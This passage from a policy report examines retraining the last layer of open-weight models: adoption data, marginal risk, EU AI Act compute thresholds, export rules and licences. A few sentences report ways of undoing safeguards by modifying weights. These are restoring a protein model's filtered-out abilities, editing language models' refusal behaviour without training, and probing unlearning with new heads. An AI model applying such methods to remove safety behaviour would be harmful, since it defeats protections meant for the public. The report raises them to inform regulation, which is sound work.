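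Most retrained heads probably never reach Hugging Face. A company that fits one to its own customer messages has little reason to upload it, and Longpre's group excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. Downloads of feature-extraction models are no better as a measure, because many people use text features for search, which compares the features directly and needs no head. Automated software tests also inflate the counts by repeatedly fetching certain old models.

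Downloads on the site have also shifted away from the models best suited to this method. Models that produce text features or classify text made up 75% of downloads up to 2022 but 23% in 2025, when text generators made up another 20% and image generators 23%. People who adapt these generators often change more than the last layer. LoRA and similar methods grew from under 1% of downloads to about 9% over the same period.

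### Chinese models in American companies

In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on their investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models. The committees' Republican chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, say firms use these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and close in performance to the best American systems.

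Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 customer-support cases and calls a day. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least 5,000 dollars to run. Both companies told the lawmakers' committees they had paid the models' developers nothing.

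A third company, Anysphere, makes the Cursor coding tool. It built a coding model called Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi and says the new model performs comparably to top OpenAI and Anthropic models at a fraction of the cost, according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

These cases support the first step of the argument, that a release gives others the developer's expensive work for free. They give much less support to the idea that this work spreads through new heads. Airbnb's assistant and summaries and Anysphere's coding model all generate text, and Airbnb fine-tuned its summarising model. The cases also can't show how common such use is. The committees chose them and, as Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes, call them "illustrative, not exhaustive".

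Free models can also be hard to replace. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system would take six months. The committees compare this with the case of Huawei, the Chinese telecoms firm whose equipment Congress later paid to remove from American networks. They argue that models are harder to trace, because a company can adapt one, rename it and build it into other products. Free downloads also leave no payment records, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models.

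The chairs' 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, The Record). They do not propose to end open release, and they acknowledge that running a Chinese model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China, which is the privacy advantage of downloaded weights.

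### Medical, scientific and other benefits

The same properties that make released weights easy to misuse also make them useful to people with good purposes and little money. A hospital with a few hundred scans labelled by its specialists can fit a head on its own computers without sending patient records anywhere. It can check the result against its own cases, keep the model unchanged for years, and attach the head to an earlier layer if the last one has lost too much detail. Medical images are still difficult to handle with frozen features, so some hospitals will need to fine-tune the model, which the weights also allow.

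Bengio and colleagues mention medical note-taking, legal drafting and adaptation to minority languages as uses that a large developer might not serve. Tse and colleagues add use in places without reliable internet, and by security teams that want to inspect and adapt a model on their own systems to find software flaws. Many of these uses involve generation, so they depend more on the whole model and on fine-tuning than on new heads.

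Releasing weights also helps research, because many experiments on how networks work require access to the weights, and outside researchers can repeat a measurement only if the model stays the same. Several findings about last-layer retraining, including the effect of attaching a head to an earlier layer, depended on models that other people had released. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model near the frontier.

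It is less certain how much of this potential people have realised. In Laufer and colleagues' data, adapted models list fewer languages than their parents and shift overwhelmingly towards English, so the language example seems weaker. The listings may miss some languages, and one good model for a small language could matter a great deal to its speakers, but most adaptation on the site is evidently not meant to serve neglected languages.

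Models built on the same features can also inherit the same flaws. If a hundred hospitals fit heads to the same frozen network and its features don't capture some kind of lesion, all hundred may miss that lesion. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each hospital has to notice it, install it and refit its head.

### Marginal risk

To judge a release, one has to ask what it changes. Bengio and colleagues define *marginal risk* as the extent to which a release increases risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. It is the difference between two situations:

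marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

When an ability needs only a new last layer (a head), other public models with good features and services that sell features usually exist already, and sometimes a finished classifier does too. If the best head on existing features scores 84% and a head on the released model's features scores 86%, the release has added 2 percentage points. A release can add more in a field with few public features, but the gain may still be small. For example, the features of the genome model Evo 2 improved only modestly on those of an ordinary language model.

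A gain in accuracy also has to affect what someone decides to do. Chan and colleagues argue that cheaper adaptation leads more people to attempt harm, because it lowers the cost while their motives stay the same. How much this matters depends on adaptation's share of the total cost. If adapting a model accounts for $5,000 of a $100,000 attack, making adaptation free saves only 5%. But classification may be most of the work in sorting millions of private messages by political opinion, so a cheaply retrained last layer could make that project possible. Cheaper adaptation also helps defenders, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge substantial uncertainty about how the balance between attack and defence will change.

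Choosing the baseline is difficult. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b before its release. On a test of practical biology knowledge, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, but other open-weight models such as DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2 scored about the same. The release therefore added little on this test beyond what those open-weight models already offered, though it would have added a lot if only closed models had been able to score this well. OpenAI's researchers nevertheless concluded that the release could add some new biological capability.

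Bengio and colleagues also report the more basic criticism that small increments accumulate. Suppose a rule permits any release that raises risk by no more than 5% over the current level. Twenty permitted releases can then raise it by a factor of 1.05²⁰, or about 2.7. Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next, so every developer can truthfully say that it changed little. Two developers can even alternate releases, each citing the other's latest model as the baseline.

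Also comparing every release with a fixed baseline date would show the total added risk, though it wouldn't settle which developer should have stopped. The total might overstate the danger if defences have improved since then. Benefits accumulate in the same way. If a hospital could already fit an equally accurate head to an older model, the newest release has added little for that hospital, but all twenty releases together may have given it tools it could never have built. Weighing the accumulated risk of twenty releases against the benefit of only the latest one would bias the comparison against release, and doing the reverse would bias it in favour.

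## How do laws and licences treat a user who changes only the last layer?

Under European law, someone who retrains only the last layer of a released model almost never takes on the duties of the model's developer, but may have duties because of the new classifier's purpose. The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose AI models*, such as large language models, and *AI systems*, the finished products that contain them. Most duties fall on the *provider*, who develops a model or system and puts it on the market under their own name. The Act does not specify when a *downstream modifier*, someone who changes another party's model, becomes the provider of the changed model.

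### One third of the original computation

Under the European Commission's (2025) *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the large-scale risks specific to the most capable models). The Commission's indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

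Llama 3.1 8B took about 7 × 10²³ operations to pretrain, so its threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³. The ten-class head in the earlier cost example needs about 8 × 10¹⁶, including the pass that computes the features. The threshold is roughly three million times higher. Full fine-tuning would also fall far short of the threshold, since a user would have to train on the same 10,000 texts nearly a million times to reach it.

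A modifier who can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute uses a fixed threshold instead. The threshold is a third of 10²³ operations for most general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. Even the lower threshold is about 400,000 times the compute needed to train the new head.

Many of the image networks that people adapt this way probably fall outside these rules. Under the Commission's indicative test, a general-purpose model is one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language or turn text into images or video. DINOv3 only produces features, so someone who fits a flower classifier to it is unlikely to be modifying a general-purpose model.

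Someone who gives a language model a ten-class head would not become the provider of a general-purpose model, because a program that can only sort texts into ten topics is hardly general-purpose any more. The head does make the model far less general, which is arguably a significant change if the wording about generality is taken literally. The compute test matters more for someone who retrains the output matrix and keeps a model that writes text.

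The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third figure in 2026. EU legislators amended the Act that year, but the changes described in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) concern other matters, mainly deadlines for high-risk systems. (The law firm gives 2026 dates for the guidelines on general-purpose models, but the Commission's publication page dates them 18 July 2025.) The Commission has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it, and expects more modifiers to cross the threshold as they use more compute.

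The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The one-third figure is also only indicative, so a modification that uses little compute but has large effects could in principle count as significant. However, in its answers to common questions, the European Commission writes that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", when they exceed one third.

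Even then, their duties cover only the modification. They must document what they changed, publish a summary of the data they added and have a copyright policy for those data. If the original model has systemic risk, they must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Its AI Office sent providers of general-purpose models their first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026).

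### Duties that depend on the use

The rules for AI systems apply regardless of how much computation the user needed. If a company trains a new last layer on Llama's features to score job applications, it does not become the provider of Llama, but it is the provider of the AI system it has built. If it uses that system for its own hiring, it is also the *deployer*, the Act's term for an organisation that uses an AI system in its work.

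Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. According to Mayer Brown, the Commission's May 2026 draft guidance treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main input to the decision. A tool that only points a recruiter to relevant documents may count as preparatory and not be subject to the high-risk rules.

| Use of the new head | Provider of the general-purpose model? | Duties for the system |
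|---|---|---|
| Sorting a company's own messages by topic | No | Usually light |
| Ranking job applicants | No | High-risk duties from December 2027 |
| Finding lesions, as part of a regulated medical device | No | High-risk duties from August 2028 |

The table shows the postponed dates set by the 2026 amendments. Systems already in service by those dates are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A company that keeps the same applicant-ranking head could therefore stay outside the rules for years, but it isn't clear whether refitting that head to new data would count as a significant design change.

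A modifier can also turn somebody else's ordinary system into a high-risk one. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that the modifier may then become the provider of the modified system. A vague description can also make a system high-risk. For example, a head that scores the quality of writing could be used to mark school essays or rank job applications. Under the draft guidance, a provider who presents it as suitable for anything, without excluding such uses, has a high-risk system.

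Builders of high-risk systems may get little help from the developer of an open model. The Act normally requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it for companies that build on it, but exempts models released under a free and open-source licence unless they pose systemic risk. The company with the hiring tool could therefore have to account for a system whose frozen layers it knows little about.

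### Is computation a good test?

A compute test's main advantage is that people can apply it before they start training. A user who knows the model's size and the amount of data can estimate the operations with one multiplication, and the Commission accepts estimates within 30%. A Commission spokesperson told The Stack that the related criterion for general-purpose models should be fairly easy for companies to apply. For a new head, the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand without changing the test's result.

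The test also spares very many small users. Laufer and colleagues counted 1.86 million models on Hugging Face alone. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, warns that direct rules for such a large and varied group could be impractical and stifle innovation. It considers alternatives such as requiring the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, or clarifying how existing liability law applies to modifiers. The first is difficult once the weights are public.

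But compute is a poor measure of how much a model's abilities change. Maiwald and colleagues restored a protein model's filtered-out abilities with less than half a percent of its pretraining compute, about an eightieth of what a one-third rule would allow. The protein model isn't a general-purpose model in the Act's sense, but the same could happen with one that is. HeadEdit changed when language models refuse requests and call tools, without any gradient training. Conversely, a developer could use a third of the original compute to train on more data of the same kind and change the model very little.

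The Commission measures modifications relative to the original model because the same extra data takes more compute on a larger model, and it doesn't want to discourage people from modifying small ones. Oddly, this means that someone modifying a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train can use up to 3.3 × 10²⁴ before reaching the threshold, which is more than four times what it took to pretrain Llama 3.1 8B from scratch.

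These objections are stronger for fine-tuning than for a new head. Fine-tuning can give a model new abilities, and a company that does it with little compute takes on no duties as a model provider. A new classification head leaves the model's features unchanged, and the harm it can do depends mostly on what its labels are used for. Rules about uses, such as hiring, therefore suit a new head better than rules about models, though they do little to stop someone who intends harm and ignores them.

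The law firm Orrick, in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider usually remains responsible for a model modified below the one-third threshold, even though the Act doesn't oblige modifiers to tell that provider anything. A likely exception is a modifier who markets the model under their own name. Orrick also notes that the guidelines don't settle whether several small modifications count together towards the threshold, and advises companies to keep a running total. This hardly matters for someone who only fits heads, because reaching the threshold would take about three million of them.

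### China and the United States

Export controls can affect which models are available to adapt. China proposed controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026, but the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Someone abroad who has downloaded Alibaba's Qwen could therefore keep retraining its last layer.

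The rules for future releases are less certain. The draft would simplify licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that some would still need a licence. ChinaTalk reports in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) that exporters have to register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. A Chinese company that fits a private head to a public model is a harder case, because only the frozen layers are already public.

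The United States appears to have no federal law that determines when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it. California's frontier AI law applies mainly to models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*). Llama 3.1 8B took less than a hundredth of that, and training a new last layer adds almost nothing.

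Rules based on a model's origin would treat the same user very differently. If Congress adopted the House chairs' proposed ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and applied it to adapted versions, a user who had changed only the last layer would have a weak defence, because nearly all the weights would still be the Chinese developer's.

### Licences, use policies and model cards

A developer who releases weights can also set private rules. A *licence* grants permission to copy and change the model, sometimes with conditions. An *acceptable use policy* lists forbidden uses. A *model card* describes the model, usually on its download page, but isn't binding by itself.

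Permissive licences place few conditions on people who modify a model. Under Apache 2.0, the most common licence for open-weight models, anyone who distributes a modified version must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. These conditions don't apply to a user who keeps the classifier private. It is doubtful whether they apply to someone who publishes only a new head, because that person shares none of the original weights.

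Apache 2.0 and similar licences are copyright licences written for software, and Chae and colleagues point out that it is much less clear what counts as a derivative of a model than of software. They also think courts are less likely to recognise copyright in weights than in source code, because copyright requires a human author. If the weights have no copyright, the developer has much less to enforce under the licence.

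Chae's group examined the 500 most downloaded open-weight models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 85.0% had an explicit licence, but only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy that the card or licence mentioned. Permissive licences covered 61.4%. The group give several reasons why even an existing policy may not bind a modifier:

- American courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website merely links to, when users had no proper notice of them and never agreed to them.
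- Apache 2.0 grants broad rights without conditions on use, so a separate policy that forbids some uses conflicts with the licence.
- The developer usually has no way to find out what people do with downloaded weights.

Qwen illustrates the first two problems. Alibaba has published a usage policy for it, but releases most versions under Apache 2.0 and doesn't mention the policy in their model cards. A user could download Qwen, read everything on the page, fit a head for a forbidden purpose and never learn that a policy exists. Meta makes its use policy for Llama part of the licence, which gives the policy a firmer legal basis.

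For companies that license a model by contract, Orrick suggests stronger terms, including a duty to report modifications, audit rights and compensation for fines. These terms are hard to combine with open release. To qualify for the AI Act's open-source exemptions, a licence has to let people use, modify and redistribute the model freely, though the Commission accepts proportionate safety terms that restrict uses posing a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, doesn't allow a licence to exclude any field of use. A licence with such a safety term could qualify as open-source under the AI Act but fail the Initiative's definition.

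Chae and colleagues propose to make the three documents work together. They would rewrite Apache 2.0 for models and attach a use policy to it, so that accepting one means accepting the other. They would also add a safety card that records which other models and synthetic data shaped a model, how its developer trained its behaviour, and how it fails under realistic misuse. They acknowledge that developers may describe their own models too favourably and that licences are hard to enforce across borders. To address this, they would rely partly on outside audits, warnings shown at download, and websites that remove models linked to repeated misuse.

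The survey gives stronger evidence that use policies are rare than it does about the quality of safety information, which it measured largely by searching for keywords. The remedy would also work better for published models than for private heads. A large company might obey a clear licence to avoid a lawsuit, but a website can't remove a head that someone fits at home and never uploads.

Better model cards could still help honest users. Someone who trains a new last layer needs to know the exact version of the frozen model, what its developer left out of the training data, and which flaws people have found in its features. They can learn almost nothing about the resulting classifier from tests of how often the original chat model refuses requests.

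### What the open-weight risk framework asks for

Under the voluntary framework that Tse and colleagues published in November 2026, most of the work falls to developers before release. The framework covers only open-weight models near the frontier. Developers should judge a model by what a well-resourced modifier could make it do. To find out, they should fine-tune it for dangerous tasks themselves and compare the result with what other models can already do. If the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, they can publish the weights. If it is tolerable only with safeguards, they should release the model in stages or to approved users, and if it is unacceptable, they should suspend the release. Z.AI says it followed a staged process with GLM-5.3 in 2026, starting with tests by selected security partners and ending with the release of the weights.

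The framework also lists ways of tampering with weights that developers should consider, including fine-tuning, editing, pruning and merging. It doesn't list fitting a new head to frozen features. A developer who has already tried full fine-tuning would usually learn little more from fitting a new head, but the test takes minutes and could expose unlearning that changed a model's answers but left its features intact.

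Websites that host models have a larger role because the developer can no longer control access. Tse's group want these sites to check who their users are, monitor use where they can, and keep model cards and test results easy to find. The group also note that restrictions on the original model often disappear when someone uploads a modified version. These checks can't be applied to a user who already has the weights and keeps the new head private.

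Under the framework, modifiers should set up internal governance suited to their role, but the guidance for them is far less detailed than the guidance for developers. The framework has no separate standard for someone who changes only the last layer, and Tse and colleagues leave open who should be responsible when a person modifies a released model for harmful purposes.
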